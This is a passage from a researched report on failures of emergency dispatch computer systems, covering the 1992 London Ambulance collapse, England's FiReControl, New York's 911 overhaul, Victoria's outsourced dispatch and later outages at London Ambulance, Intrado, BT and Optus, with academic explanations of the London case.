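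The investigators accepted that some radio and tracking faults were hard to reproduce outside real use, but they thought testers could have written an automated test with a suitable number of missing and inconsistent messages. The months of partial use had given London the information it needed to design one. The service also did not formally calculate how much traffic the new system would add to the radio network. A December 1991 memo scheduled a full review of radio capacity for after the launch.

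Independent checking might have exposed these gaps. Systems Options had a part-time quality assurance worker, but this person was not independent of the company and, in the investigators' view, needed the power to delay the project. An outside consultancy offered to do the checking, but the service did not reply because the project team thought Systems Options could check its own work and wanted to avoid the cost. Robin Bloomfield, the safety consultant, told Watts and Mackinnon that he would have expected a detailed safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. They also report that the nuclear and transport industries routinely send such software to an independent assessor.

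Sackville also told MPs that a project board had managed the work in line with PRINCE, a standard project management method. The inquiry found that nobody on the team had used PRINCE before. The main members took a short course and applied parts of the method early on, but did not keep it up. The director who did most of the managing had no real experience of large software projects and still had his normal job to do.

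### Training and trust

The investigators found that London's control staff and crews had "overwhelmingly positive" attitudes to information technology, but they believed just as widely that this system, and the way managers had introduced it, was wrong.

Much of the training took place well before the original launch date of January 1992. By October, some staff had gone nearly a year without using what they had learned, and the software had since changed. In the control room, trainer and trainee both had to sign that the trainee had reached the required level, but the training was inconsistent and sometimes incomplete. A signature from 1991 could therefore be very weak evidence that someone could operate the version in use a year later.

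Control staff and crews also trained separately. Cunio's account of the Williams seminar describes crews who had nothing to do while on standby. If they had understood the controllers' system, they could have realised something was wrong and raised the alarm.

The software took several seconds to fill each screen, so at the start of a shift control room staff opened all the screens they expected to need. This saved waiting later, but it cluttered their displays and used up the workstations' memory, which slowed the workstations down further.

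Crews also had complaints. The software chose the vehicle its records showed as nearest, whatever its home station, so crews worked further and further from familiar streets and had longer drives back at the end of a shift. Stations no longer had a say in which ambulance to send. Crews spoke less with the control room, which made relations more impersonal. Because of tracking errors, some crews also made journeys that a closer ambulance should have made. Crews passed their complaints on to control staff, whose confidence then fell too.

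Managers had hoped the software would end local habits such as stations choosing their own vehicles. The investigators called this hope "misguided or naive". A crew that disagreed with an order could still send a different ambulance or fail to report its status, and the software handled both badly. A local swap of vehicles that might once have needed only a brief radio message now produced an exception message that someone had to resolve by hand.

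### The charge of wilful misuse

Managers constantly blamed the system's problems on deliberate misuse by crews. The investigators found some probable misreporting and a good deal of circumstantial evidence that crews had damaged or misused tracking equipment. But Datatrak said that resistance in London was no greater than at other organisations. Its subcontractors had also installed some of the equipment badly, so a faulty tracking unit was not proof of sabotage.

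The control room could not tell a report that a crew had withheld from one that the radio had lost. Managers and unions had distrusted each other since a bitter pay dispute in 1989–90, which made it easy to suspect crews of withholding reports deliberately. If deliberate misuse had been the main cause of the system's problems, the system should have worked much better with cooperative crews. The trial of status reports and tracking began with the crews that managers considered most supportive, and it still ran into missing reports, jammed radio channels and wrong locations. This evidence is not conclusive, since the trial later spread to other divisions, but it fits the inquiry's view that deliberate misuse was only one of many causes and probably a small one.

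Frustration with the failures may also have caused some of the misuse. The investigators doubted that even excellent industrial relations would have rescued a system so incomplete and unstable. In October 1992 Bottomley, the health secretary, told MPs that crews must press the buttons at the right moment. By February 1993 she had conceded that the system "requires perfect use throughout" (Hansard, 1993) and that managers should have heard the concerns of everyone working with it.

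### The pressure for speed

The inquiry describes a "fear of failure" among managers. Many staff believed they could lose their jobs or be moved to other posts if they challenged a deadline. Early in 1991 a reorganisation removed 53 of the service's 268 senior and middle management posts. That May, the month the Board approved the purchase, Campbell-Savours (1991) said in a parliamentary motion, *London Ambulance Service*, that Wilby was "taking a heavy toll on morale". It would not be surprising if people in this position recorded their doubts in minutes but did not pursue them.

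Wilby was under pressure too. The health authority, MPs, patients and the press all wanted faster ambulances, and the investigators thought it "by no means certain" that anyone would have let the service introduce the system more slowly. Their doubt is reasonable, but it only partly excuses the timetable. The investigators also called the pressure to introduce a new system "self imposed". Suppliers had offered a phased plan that would have produced something useful by the original date. Spearing, one of the service's most persistent critics in Parliament, wanted better response times but was urging the service not to start the system in October.

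The service also missed its January deadline by more than nine months without being forced to switch everything on. People were certainly less patient by the autumn, because the share of calls meeting the 14-minute standard had fallen as low as 54% in the summer. Even so, another delay would probably have been possible, though embarrassing. Sackville told the Commons that it was fair to say "the pace was forced" (Hansard, 1995).

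It is also doubtful how much of the lateness a computer could have prevented. In the same debate, Sackville said that London had not matched its crews' shifts to demand, so some stations were short-staffed at times managers knew would be busy. John Austin-Walker, an MP on the Commons health committee, said the committee had criticised the 1993 inquiry for concentrating on the computer and missing problems such as underinvestment. By the end of February 1993, with the control room back on paper and more people answering calls, the 14-minute figure had recovered to 65%, about the same as in the year before the cutover.

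## Audits and inquiries into dispatch programmes in England, New York and Victoria

The London inquiry blamed an impossible timetable, a specification written with too little help from its users, and warnings that never reached anyone who would act on them. One case cannot show whether these causes were peculiar to London in 1992, but three later programmes also led to official investigations. England tried to replace its fire control rooms between 2004 and 2010, New York City began rebuilding its 911 system in 2004, and the Australian state of Victoria handed emergency dispatch to a private company in the mid-1990s. Investigators examined each programme because it was in trouble or under suspicion, so the cases can show whether London's causes recur in troubled programmes, but not how often successful ones had the same weaknesses.

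### England's FiReControl

FiReControl was meant to replace the control rooms of England's 46 local fire and rescue services with nine regional centres on one national computer system, so that any centre could take over from another that was overloaded or out of action. The Department for Communities and Local Government expected to finish the project in October 2009 but cancelled it in December 2010. According to the National Audit Office's *The failure of the FiReControl project* (2011), FiReControl wasted at least £469 million.

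Most of that money went on software that nobody used and buildings that stood empty. The department had spent £250 million by March 2011 and faced at least another £247 million in building costs over the next 24 years, which adds up to £497 million. The difference from the earlier total is about equal to the £22.5 million settlement that the contractor paid plus £5.7 million of equipment that the department kept. A ministerial statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2011), gives a slightly lower total of £443 million.

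The estimates changed a great deal along the way:

| Date of estimate | Cost to the department | Overall result after savings |
|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | £120 million | £86 million saved |
| January 2005 | £120 million | £42 million saved |
| June 2007 | £340 million | £50 million net cost |
| July 2008 | £380 million | £211 million net cost |
| May 2009 | £380 million | £218 million net cost |
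| December 2010 | £635 million | No estimate |

The best-known comparison, from £120 million to £635 million, somewhat exaggerates the growth in estimated cost, because the later figure is in 2010–11 prices rather than 2004–05 prices and includes building leases up to 2035, whereas the first stops at the end of the project. But the first estimate was also plainly too low, because it left out installing equipment in the centres and the local work needed to move into them. Between June 2007 and July 2008 the department also cut its forecast of savings from £23 million a year to £8 million, which probably weakened the business case more than the extra £40 million in costs.

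### Local services that did not have to take part

The department was building a national system for 46 independent fire services, but no law or contract required them to use the new centres.

In April 2000 the consultants Mott MacDonald concluded that nine control rooms would be the most efficient number, but warned that England could not cut to nine in the short to medium term and recommended 21 instead. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the government wanted a fire service better able to cope with national emergencies, and in 2003 the same consultants updated their report and supported regional control rooms. The department approved the project before it had finished the business case. An official review in April 2004 criticised the project's "extraordinarily fast pace" and found a significant risk of failure.

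When the National Audit Office surveyed England's 46 fire services in 2011, 27 replied. Of these, 22 were dissatisfied with how the department had consulted them before approving the project, and 23 with their part in designing the software. Unhappy services may have been more likely to reply, and all of them replied knowing that the project had failed. But even if the other 19 were satisfied, half of all the services were dissatisfied with their part in the design. The complaint was not just hindsight, because a Commons committee had concluded in 2006 that opposition from the fire service was the greatest risk to the project.

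The department had assumed that the contractor could mostly join up existing components. But the services worked so differently that key components needed substantial changes, and in 2009 reviewers were still pointing to 45 sets of operating rules that needed standardising. Nobody had agreed common ways of working when the project ended. This specification gap was like London's but harder to close, because dozens of separate organisations had to agree on how to work, whereas London's managers could have asked their own crews.

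The National Audit Office attributes the failure mainly to an attempt to impose a system on unwilling local bodies, but this may put too much weight on their resistance. In April 2008 the contractor, the defence company EADS, reported that the technology it was using to build the dispatch component did not work, so even willing local bodies would have had nothing to install. The two problems were connected, though, because workshops with fire services to settle what they needed did not begin until June 2009, more than two years after EADS signed the contract.

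### A contract that was hard to enforce or end

The department agreed to pay EADS when it reached milestones, most of them near the end of the work. This meant the department paid little until something worked, but it caused problems for both sides. With few early milestones, the department had little evidence to show that EADS was failing. EADS ran short of cash on the project, and in December 2007 the department brought forward almost £10 million of payments to help.

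By June 2010 the department doubted that the system would ever be adequate, but its lawyers advised that ending the contract could require substantial compensation. It therefore activated a milestone that required a working system by mid-2011, recorded each breach, and declared EADS in material breach in November 2010. An early milestone with a test would have given the department either assurance or a reason to stop years earlier.

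Delay was more expensive because the department bought the buildings before the software. The first two centres were ready in June 2007, three months after the department signed the software contract. By March 2011 it had spent £32 million on the upkeep of empty centres.

The FireControl project had five senior officials in overall charge and four project directors in about six years, so few people stayed long enough to see the consequences of their decisions. Consultancy accounted for £68.6 million of the £89.8 million spent on the national team. In the Department for Communities and Local Government's news release *Department responds to criticism of FireControl project*, a spokesman said that the failings dated from 2004 to 2008. This defence is only partly right, because although management improved in 2009, a review that October still found "a cultural failing to share bad news early".

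The department estimated that continuing would cost £390 million and that stopping and upgrading local control rooms would cost between £310 million and £400 million, so cancelling was not clearly cheaper. It stopped mainly because it could not be sure of getting a working system for the money. London's managers went ahead in October 1992 despite a similar uncertainty.

FiReControl never handled a live emergency call, so it is evidence of how programmes fail but not of how the software would have behaved on a busy night. Even so, 17 of the 27 fire services that replied to the survey said the cancellation had significantly harmed their operations, largely because they had postponed upgrades or made do with interim ones while they waited.

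### New York's 911 programme

New York's Emergency Communications Transformation Program began in 2004. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report On The Hewlett-Packard System Integration Contract Expenditures* (2012), the programme aimed to bring police, fire and ambulance call taking and dispatch together in two centres. Peters (2015), the city's investigations commissioner, told the city council that Mayor Bill de Blasio halted work in May 2014 after learning of delays and overspending.

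The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI Investigation into the City's Program to Overhaul the 911 System* (2015) attributes the delays and extra costs to "significant mismanagement". The programme was originally due to be completed in 2007, and *City's 911 Upgrade Is Almost $1 Billion Dollars Over Budget* (Inoa, 2015) gives the new date as 2017.

Accounts of the overspending differ. International Business Times' *New York City's 911 Upgrade Was Mismanaged, Mired In Delays* puts the total cost at $2.03 billion, at least $700 million over budget, which fits the original budget of $1.345 billion that Inoa reports. The journalist Juan González told Democracy Now! that costs had risen by more than a billion dollars, and that officials had hidden about $200 million of them in other city agencies' budgets. If the $2.03 billion excludes the hidden money, the overrun would be nearly $900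 million, still below González's figure.

The hidden costs were part of a wider problem. DNAinfo (2015) reports that investigators found officials had sanitised documents and created an "environment that discouraged truthfulness". London's written warnings were accurate but were not passed on, so better reporting lines would have helped there. In New York, they would only have delivered the sanitised documents faster. An overseer in New York's position needs evidence that the project's managers do not control, such as an independent test of the software.

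New York also relied heavily on contractors. West (2014) quotes the city's comptroller, Scott Stringer, saying it had outsourced critical responsibilities to consultants who were "insufficiently accountable" to it. The investigators recommended putting one person in charge, according to Associated Press' *NYC agency issues recommendations on 911 project*. This would address the confusion in New York, and England's succession of leaders suggests a similar need there. But it is not enough by itself. London's chief executive was firmly in charge, and the health authority relied on his assurances.

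### The late ambulance of June 2013

One part of the New York programme, the police department's new dispatch system, went into use in May 2013. The department had contracted with the software company Intergraph for the system in 2008, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Letter Audit Report on the Implementation of the Computer Aided Dispatch System* (2015). The system had outages early on, and when an ambulance was late in June 2013, a dispute followed over whether the software or its users had caused the delay.

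Both could have contributed. The early outages made a software fault more believable, but they do not prove that one delayed this ambulance. If a log recorded the request reaching an operator's screen, that would rule out a lost message, but it would not prove that the operator alone was to blame. People miss more when a screen is unfamiliar or their training was poor, and these are faults in how an organisation introduces a system. The London investigators faced the same difficulty with missing status reports.

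### Victoria's outsourced dispatch

Victoria chose Intergraph in December 1994 to take emergency calls and dispatch vehicles for its police, fire and ambulance services. Griffiths, who worked on the project, told Government Technology that most people had said it would take at least two years, but that the launch date of 5 September 1995 "never moved". The system went live at 2 a.m. that day, about nine months after the selection.

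Even allowing for an insider's enthusiasm, Victoria is a useful exception to London because its system did not collapse despite a fixed and apparently unrealistic deadline. One likely reason is that Victoria brought in its emergency services in stages, while London changed its whole control room in a morning. The Auditor-General of Victoria's *Victoria's multi-agency approach to Emergency services and safety* (1997) acknowledges early problems but credits the system with "clear leading edge qualities".

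Haste also did damage in Victoria. The state Auditor-General's *Contractual and Outsourcing Practices* (1997) accuses former senior managers at Melbourne's ambulance service of "total disregard" for outsourcing guidelines and normal tendering as they rushed reforms through. The Auditor-General's *Metropolitan Ambulance Service* (1997) refers to sustained criticism of slow ambulances since the early 1990s.

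### How a contract target can be met without better service

The Auditor-General of Victoria's *Test calls made to non-emergency ambulance telephone lines* (2000) describes the performance targets in Intergraph's ambulance contract. Intergraph had to answer 90% of emergency calls within 5 seconds and 90% of non-emergency calls, mostly from hospitals arranging transport, within 30 seconds. If Intergraph missed these targets, the ambulance service could withhold 10% of the monthly payment. By late 1997 the service was withholding 371,000 Australian dollars, though Intergraph disputed the service's right to do this.

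On 14 November 1997 the communications centre manager e-mailed supervisors about getting "over the wire" on these targets that month. In the e-mail, the manager told team leaders to ring the non-emergency line twice an hour through the night and for most of the weekend, after checking that someone was logged in to answer.

Such calls improve the figures because staff who are expecting a call answer it quickly. Suppose there are *N* real calls, staff answer a share *p* of them in time, and they answer all *n* test calls in time. The measured share is then

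(*pN* + *n*) / (*N* + *n*)

This reaches 90% when *n* is at least 10*N*(0.9 − *p*). For each percentage point the real service falls below 90%, the company needs one test call for every ten real calls.

The contract was based on 179 non-emergency calls a day, or about 5,500 in December, so making up a shortfall of one percentage point would have taken about 550 test calls. William M Mercer, actuaries hired to check the call figures, estimated that staff made about 300 test calls that month and probably no more than 400. Even 400 would have changed the result only if the true figure was above about 89.3%. The schedule in the e-mail called for 206 test calls a week, or more than 900 in December, so staff seem to have followed it incompletely or for only part of the month.

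Another weakness of the contract was that the answering targets did not apply in any month when total calls exceeded an agreed benchmark by more than 10%. For December 1997 the limit was 28,235 calls, and Intergraph recorded 29,375. Mercer pointed out that the total would have been over the limit even without the test calls, and concluded that those calls had brought the company no financial advantage.

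Two facts weaken that conclusion. The ambulance service was withholding money until the answering figures improved, and it released half after December's results. The benchmark was also out of date, because since June 1997 the recorded total had included two telephone lines, carrying up to 2,000 emergency calls a month, that the benchmark had left out. The parties raised the benchmark from 828 to 912 calls a day in March 1999. At that level the limit for a 31-day month would have been 31,099 calls, and the targets would have applied in December 1997. Some of the increase may reflect later growth in demand, but the omitted lines mattered far more than the test calls. By the state's own account, the volume of calls had kept the targets from applying in all but two months between June 1997 and December 1999.

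### Whether the test calls were deliberate manipulation

The e-mail's wording and the quiet hours it specified suggest an attempt to make the figures look better. The ambulance service's solicitors read it that way, and one team leader who received a similar direction apparently did too. But a dispatch specialist confirmed that call centres normally make test calls when they rearrange telephone queues, as Intergraph was doing. Intergraph had also made real improvements, including software that sped up call answering, so the faster answering times were probably mostly real, whatever the manager intended.

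The state's investigation could not establish whether anyone was using test calls to improve the figures. The bureau overseeing the contract told a ministerial committee in April 1999 that Mercer's audit had addressed the allegations. Two weeks later, Mercer's principal wrote that the work "was not meant to ascertain" this. An Intergraph executive asked seven staff whether anyone had told them to do something illegal, but one of the seven was the manager who had sent the e-mail. The Auditor-General of Victoria was unsurprised that nobody came forward, and left the question of intent to a Royal Commission. The commission's final report reached the state parliament on 27 November 2001, according to Public Record Office Victoria's *Report of the Metropolitan Ambulance Service Royal Commission* (2021).

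A target can also mislead when every call counted is real. The Victorian Auditor-General's later audit, *Emergency Response ICT Systems*, found that the state's dispatch authority met its standards for call taking when all systems were working, but consistently missed those for dispatching ambulances. A patient waits for both steps, so an answer within five seconds is little help if the call then sits in a queue. A target covering the time from the first ring to the ambulance's arrival would be harder to meet by answering quickly but dispatching slowly. However, a contractor that only answers and dispatches could fairly object that it does not control the crews or the traffic.

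### What the three programmes share with London

The most consistent similarity is that people in charge received a more favourable account of events than the evidence supported. London's board did not see critical reviews, England's project team was slow to share bad news, New York's officials edited their documents, and Victoria's committee was told that an audit had settled a question the audit had not examined. This kind of failure is easier to find in hindsight, but it occurred in four organisations whose programmes had very different outcomes.

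Other parts of the London diagnosis apply less consistently to these programmes. England repeated London's failure to involve users on a larger scale. Haste harmed England's programme and Victoria's tendering, but Victoria's system still worked. Choosing the cheapest bidder, which drew much attention in London, does not explain the problems in England, where EADS was a large company and the contract took more than two years to award.

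None of these programmes had an operational collapse closely comparable to London's. FiReControl took no calls, Victoria's dispatch kept running, and the New York dispute concerned one ambulance. The three cases therefore support the London inquiry's findings about management much more strongly than its findings about how missing information can overwhelm a control room.

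## Outage investigations and untested backups

Other investigations followed outages in systems that had worked for years. Any large computer system will stop sometimes, and the effect of an outage depends heavily on the fallback, the equipment and procedure that staff use instead.

A fallback has to meet four requirements. It must exist, staff must have tested it (including the switch to it), it must have enough capacity, and someone must notice that it is needed. London's standby server of 4 November 1992 existed, but nobody had set up the switch for the version of the software in use. Four later failures went wrong in different ways:

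| Failure | Did a fallback exist? | Had staff tested it? | Did it have the capacity? | Did anyone notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London ambulance dispatch, January 2017 | Yes, paper | Yes, but not at peak load | No | Yes |
| US 911 call routing, April 2014 | Yes, a second routing centre | Unclear, but it worked once used | Yes | No |
| BT's 999 service, June 2023 | Yes, a backup platform | Not well enough | No | Slowly |
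| Optus emergency calls, September 2025 | Yes, rival phone networks | Not well enough to reveal how slow the switch was | No sign of a shortage | No |

### London on New Year's Day 2017

Shortly after midnight on 1 January 2017, the busiest night of the year for England's ambulance services, London's dispatch software slowed until it was unusable. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) puts the failure at 00:30, but an earlier update to the service's board, described in Digital Health's *London Ambulance NY outage linked to high demand* (2017), put it at 00:14.

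The cause was a software upgrade 18 months earlier that had stopped the database from properly emptying its "Recycle Bin", which holds deleted items until the database clears them. When calls surged on New Year's Day, the process that managed the bin used up all the system's computing resources.

Like the memory leak of 1992, this fault built up too slowly for a short test to catch. But the service had a year and a half to find it, compared with three weeks in 1992. PA Consulting, which reviewed the service's IT, found that staff had not regularly tested and maintained the dispatch system and that the board could see little of the problem. After the failure, the service found that it did not need the Recycle Bin and switched it off.

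Heavy demand probably made an outage on New Year's Day 2017 more likely. The service had ten unplanned outages between December 2013 and November 2016, on nine different days, so about one day in 120 had an outage. If outages came at random, one would fall on New Year's Day about once in 120 years. In 2017, heavy use helped to bring the computer down and also gave the paper system more calls than it could handle. A planner who treated a computer failure and a very busy night as independent events would have badly underestimated the chance of both happening together.

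### Why a rehearsed paper system fell behind

The paper system used the same medical questions as the software, printed on a card index. Staff trained on it regularly, and the service had shut the computer down on purpose five times in 2014 and 2015 to practise. Unplanned outages had also given staff practice. Digital Health's *London Ambulance computer crashes nine times* (2006) reports that they turned to paper repeatedly during one fortnight in August 2006. Digital Health's *Christmas IT crash at London Ambulance* (2014) describes five hours on paper on Christmas Day 2013.

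On an ordinary night London takes 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6am, or about 125 an hour. On New Year's Day it regularly takes more than 2,500, or about 417 an hour. If *n* call takers each spend *t* minutes on a call, they can handle

60*n* / *t* calls an hour.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 call takers are on duty and a call takes six minutes with the computer and nine on paper. They could handle 500 calls an hour with the computer and 333 on paper. A rehearsal on an ordinary night would use less than 40% of the paper system's capacity and leave everyone satisfied. On New Year's Day, the same people would fall behind by 84 calls every hour, before counting call backs.

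Some evidence suggests that the load, rather than the use of paper, was the problem. On 26 April 2017 the service switched to paper overnight to install software fixes. The installation failed, so staff stayed on paper until 13:30, and the service reported no measurable delays in answering calls or sending ambulances. London's calls outside the midnight-to-6am period average about 235 an hour, so staff using paper apparently coped with a normal morning. The comparison is rough because staff knew about the April shutdown in advance, had received extra guidance since January, and may have had more colleagues on duty during the day.

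On New Year's Day, staff concentrated on finding the sickest patients and sent some low-risk callers to 111, the non-emergency health line. The service declared a major incident and asked neighbouring ambulance services for help, but they were also having a busy New Year and could do little. Finally, it redirected calls automatically to other emergency services, which answered and assessed 494 calls, about a fifth of the number London would normally expect in those six hours. The London service sent the ambulances for these calls.

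One patient's treatment may have been delayed. A call taker gave the patient, who was conscious and breathing, the second-highest priority. The national standard for that priority was for an ambulance to arrive within eight minutes in 75% of cases, but none was immediately available. The call taker stayed on the line and raised the priority when the patient got worse. An ambulance arrived 12 minutes after the priority was raised, but the patient had died. The reviews left it to the coroner to determine the effect of the delay and identified no other significant harm to patients.

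That finding is plausible, partly because the service had brought in extra clinicians for the night, who could reassess people as they waited. But it comes from the service's own report, though two national health bodies checked it. Campaign4Change's *is London Ambulance Service’s back-up system “public endurance”?* (2017) records that a former London paramedic told the BBC some people had waited an hour.

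### Getting back from paper to the computer

Staff had the computer running again within 90 minutes, but normal operations took another four hours to return, so the software was available for most of the disruption.

The system's records stopped at about half past midnight, so they didn't include the calls that staff had since taken on paper, the patients still waiting or the ambulances already on their way. Dispatching from those records would have repeated the problem of October 1992, when the software chose vehicles using wrong information. Staff first had to copy the paper records into the system.

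At the usual New Year rate, about 625 calls arrive in 90 minutes. Copying them at three minutes each would take more than 31 hours of staff time, and the people best able to do it were also needed on the phones. Meanwhile, about seven new calls were arriving every minute. The service says it worked on paper for around six hours, so many of these calls probably had to be copied too.

The paper forms' numbering made matters worse. Each form had its own number, but staff added a computer number afterwards, which could attach a record to the wrong call. One review recommended using the form's number from the start, including on crews' patient notes. It also recommended a laminated card showing which boxes staff must fill in. These changes are small, but they address the longest part of the failure.

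Together, the technical investigation and four reviews made 55 recommendations. By late June 2017 the service and its partners had completed 23 and were working on the other 32. One recommendation was to include planned shutdowns, where possible, in the preparations for events such as New Year's Eve and the Notting Hill Carnival. This is hard to do well because a shutdown on a quiet night reveals little about capacity, while one on a very busy night endangers patients. A reasonable compromise would be to time each step during a rehearsal on a quiet night and calculate how many people the same work would need at the peak.

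Another recommendation was to look for a technical alternative to paper. London had one in June 2011, when it tried to switch to new dispatch software called CommandPoint. The new system had technical problems and staff resorted to paper, but the service was able to return to its old software. It completed the move to CommandPoint the following year, and by 2017 it could no longer go back to the old system.

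### Unnoticed failure in the American 911 network

Failures in 2014, 2023 and 2025 happened in the telephone networks that carry emergency calls to control rooms, not in the dispatch systems. Dispatchers and their software were ready, but calls reached them late or not at all. These cases are still useful because each network had a fallback that should have kept calls moving.

Just before midnight Pacific time on 9 April 2014, a routing centre in Englewood, Colorado, stopped delivering 911 calls to 81 emergency call centres in seven states. *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), a report by the American communications regulator, the FCC, found that more than 11 million people lost 911 service for up to six hours. Over 6,600 calls failed, though apparently nobody died as a result.

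The Colorado centre belonged to Intrado, a company that routes emergency calls for phone companies and public agencies. Its software numbered in sequence the calls to centres with older telephone lines, and Intrado's programmers had set a maximum number. When the count reached that maximum at 11:54pm, the software stopped assigning lines, and callers waited until the connection timed out.

Intrado had a duplicate routing centre in Miami that could take the traffic immediately. Staff switched to it about six hours later, and service returned almost at once. The long delay came from failing to notice what was wrong:

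- The first alarms came an hour after the failure. The software ranked them as "low level", a default setting that Intrado's administrator had accepted.
- It produced thousands of these alarms but grouped them in a summary, so they did not stand out.
- An unrelated 911 outage in Oregon misled the engineers, who spent hours thinking that the two were connected.

The low ranking also kept the system from switching to Miami automatically. Call centres had their own fallback of redirecting calls to a neighbouring centre, but in many cases the neighbour also depended on Colorado, so centres that seemed independent could fail together. London had a similar problem with its neighbours on New Year's Day.

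Officials at several call centres in northern California learned of the outage only when the FCC's investigators contacted them, because a centre whose calls aren't getting through can look the same as one having a quiet night.

One company did detect the problem from the missing calls. TCS, a contractor that routed emergency calls for the internet and phone company Comcast, compared how often Comcast asked where to send a call with how often a call centre then looked up the caller's location. A lookup normally follows each call, so TCS's system raised an alarm when there were far fewer lookups than calls. TCS told Comcast at 2:45am, and the two companies sent Comcast's callers to a backup centre. The warning was slow, but it came more than three hours before Intrado found its own fault.

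Intrado afterwards raised the maximum and began checking the counter every week. It also added an alarm that tracks the share of calls successfully processed over 15 minutes, and made calls reroute automatically if one centre cannot handle them. The alarm is more valuable than the higher maximum because it can reveal faults that nobody has thought of, rather than addressing one known fault.

### BT's failed switch to its backup

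BT answers all 999 calls in the UK and passes them to the right emergency service. On 25 June 2023 its system began cutting callers off. The disruption lasted from 06:24 to 16:56 and was the first nationwide loss of 999 since the service began in 1937, according to the UK government's *Public Emergency Call Service disruption, Sunday 25 June 2023* (2024).

According to BT Group's own timeline, the company ran the service on three groups of servers, each able to handle every 999 call by itself. Removing the faulty group would have solved the problem, but no alarm appeared, so engineers could not tell which one it was. At 07:25 they decided to move everything to a separate backup platform.

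Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) attributes the failed attempt to human error, caused by poorly documented instructions and a team that did not know the process. Engineers then put one of the original server groups back into service, but it was the faulty one. They had no alarm to guide them, and even a random choice would have had a one-in-three chance of picking the faulty group. A fault that had affected some calls became a total outage lasting more than an hour. The backup took over calls from landlines at 08:37 and from mobiles at 08:50.

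BT maintained that the backup "was ready to handle calls" and that only the transfer had gone wrong. That is generous, because staff could not switch to the backup at first, and it struggled with demand once they did. It also did not pass on callers' locations automatically, so control rooms had to ask people where they were. Each call took longer, so the same staff could answer fewer of them, as had happened with paper in London.

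The official accounts differ on how well BT had prepared. The government's review found strong evidence that BT and the emergency services regularly tested their plans, though often separately. Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) concluded that BT lacked clearly defined and tested procedures for identifying and dealing with such a failure. Ofcom's finding carries more weight here because it concerned BT's own preparations and BT admitted liability. Ofcom reduced the fine from £25 million to £17.5 million because BT admitted liability and settled the case.

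Counts of failed calls and affected callers also vary. BT provisionally counted 11,470 failed calls, and the government counted 9,641 callers who could not get through. Ofcom, which reported last, found nearly 14,000 failed attempts by 12,392 callers. None of the accounts reports confirmed serious harm to the public.

BT was also slow to warn the emergency services, emailing them at 08:01, more than an hour and a half after the trouble began. In the first phase, control rooms rang back every caller who was cut off. When the outage became total, the number of incoming calls suddenly fell, which worried control room staff. American call centres had experienced the same drop at midnight, when it was much easier to miss.

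### Thirteen hours without an alarm at Optus

Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, began upgrading a firewall (a device that controls network traffic) at 12:30 a.m. on 18 September 2025. The upgrade blocked calls to Triple Zero, the national emergency number, in part of Optus's network for 13 to 14 hours.

Optus commissioned an independent review by Kerry Schott, a former director of Australia's national broadband company. The review counted 605 people who tried to call Triple Zero, according to ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage*. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that about 75% of the emergency calls failed, which would be roughly 450. Some press reports treated all 600 or so as failures. Early reports linked the outage to four deaths, and later reports linked it to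 two.

RNZ (2025) reports that Optus gave its contractor Nokia incorrect instructions, and that Nokia then chose a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting the calls. Ordinary calls took another path through the network but emergency calls did not, which made the fault hard to see. Optus's chief executive said the company's measurements looked normal after the upgrade, and that it did not specifically monitor whether emergency calls were getting through, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. Newell, in *Optus triple-0 failure*, quotes the review's finding that staff gave early alerts only cursory attention.

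A few test calls would probably have exposed the problem. If each test call had the same 75% chance of failing as a real one, the chance of three in a row getting through would be 0.25³, or less than 2%. The company would have had to arrange the calls with the Triple Zero operators to avoid wasting their time, but that is little work for an upgrade planned weeks ahead.

Callers should also have had a fallback called camp-on, in which a phone whose own network cannot carry an emergency call moves to any other network in range. The review found that this could take 40 to 60 seconds, and iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* describes the suspicion that callers hung up before the phone had switched. Schott thought the problem might affect the whole industry, according to TelSoc's *News and Events*.

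The review listed ten mistakes by engineers and attributed them to a lack of care and discipline. Optus's chairman promised financial penalties for those responsible and dismissal in some cases. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) criticises this focus on individuals, and the criticism is partly justified. Some of the lapses were real, such as missing the meetings that assessed the work. But when ten mistakes get through in one routine job at two companies, the checks on that job are also at fault. Dismissing people also would not give Optus a way to see that emergency calls were failing.

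Australia's communications regulator took Optus to court in July 2026, alleging 1,005 breaches of the rules on emergency calls (ACMA, 2026). The figure counts legal contraventions, not callers, and each carries a maximum penalty of 250,000 Australian dollars. Optus companies had already paid more than 12 million dollars over a network outage in November 2023. On 11 September 2026, another fault disrupted some emergency calls for 76 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia* (2026).

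## Academic studies of the London failure and of the system that replaced it

Academics have written about London's 1992 dispatch failure many times, and they disagree about why it happened. Software engineers mostly blame how the ambulance service worked out what the software had to do. Organisational researchers put more weight on how well the system suited its users, or on the service's culture and finances. London offers an unusual chance to compare these explanations because the same service introduced another system in 1996 and kept it for 16 years.

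### Rival explanations

Finkelstein and Dowell presented the case at a workshop on software specification and design in 1996, and engineers have used it to test their methods ever since. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), Van Lamsweerde and Letier concluded that many of the technical problems arose because nobody had worked out in advance what could go wrong. They argued that developers have to do this while settling the requirements, because it is too late by the programming stage. Middlesex University's catalogue of software failures lists the main cause as "Ineffective SE [software engineering] practices".

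Beynon-Davies, in *Information systems 'failure'* (1995), compared London with earlier failures and used a "web" approach to organise the material. Such an approach treats a computer system as part of a web of people, equipment and past decisions, so nobody can judge the software apart from the service around it. Beynon-Davies returned to the case in 1999 with a paper on human error. On this reading, the failure lay in the interaction between the organisation and its technology.

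Greenwood, Khajeh-Hosseini and Sommerville (2010), in *Lessons from the Failure and Subsequent Success of a Complex Healthcare Sector IT Project*, use "interaction failure" more narrowly, to mean that a project delivers the right system on time and within budget but people do not use it. In a "correspondence failure" the project delivers the wrong system on time and within budget, and in a "process failure" it delivers the right system late or over budget. London fits none of these definitions exactly, because its system was late, over budget and wrong for the job, and staff did use it.

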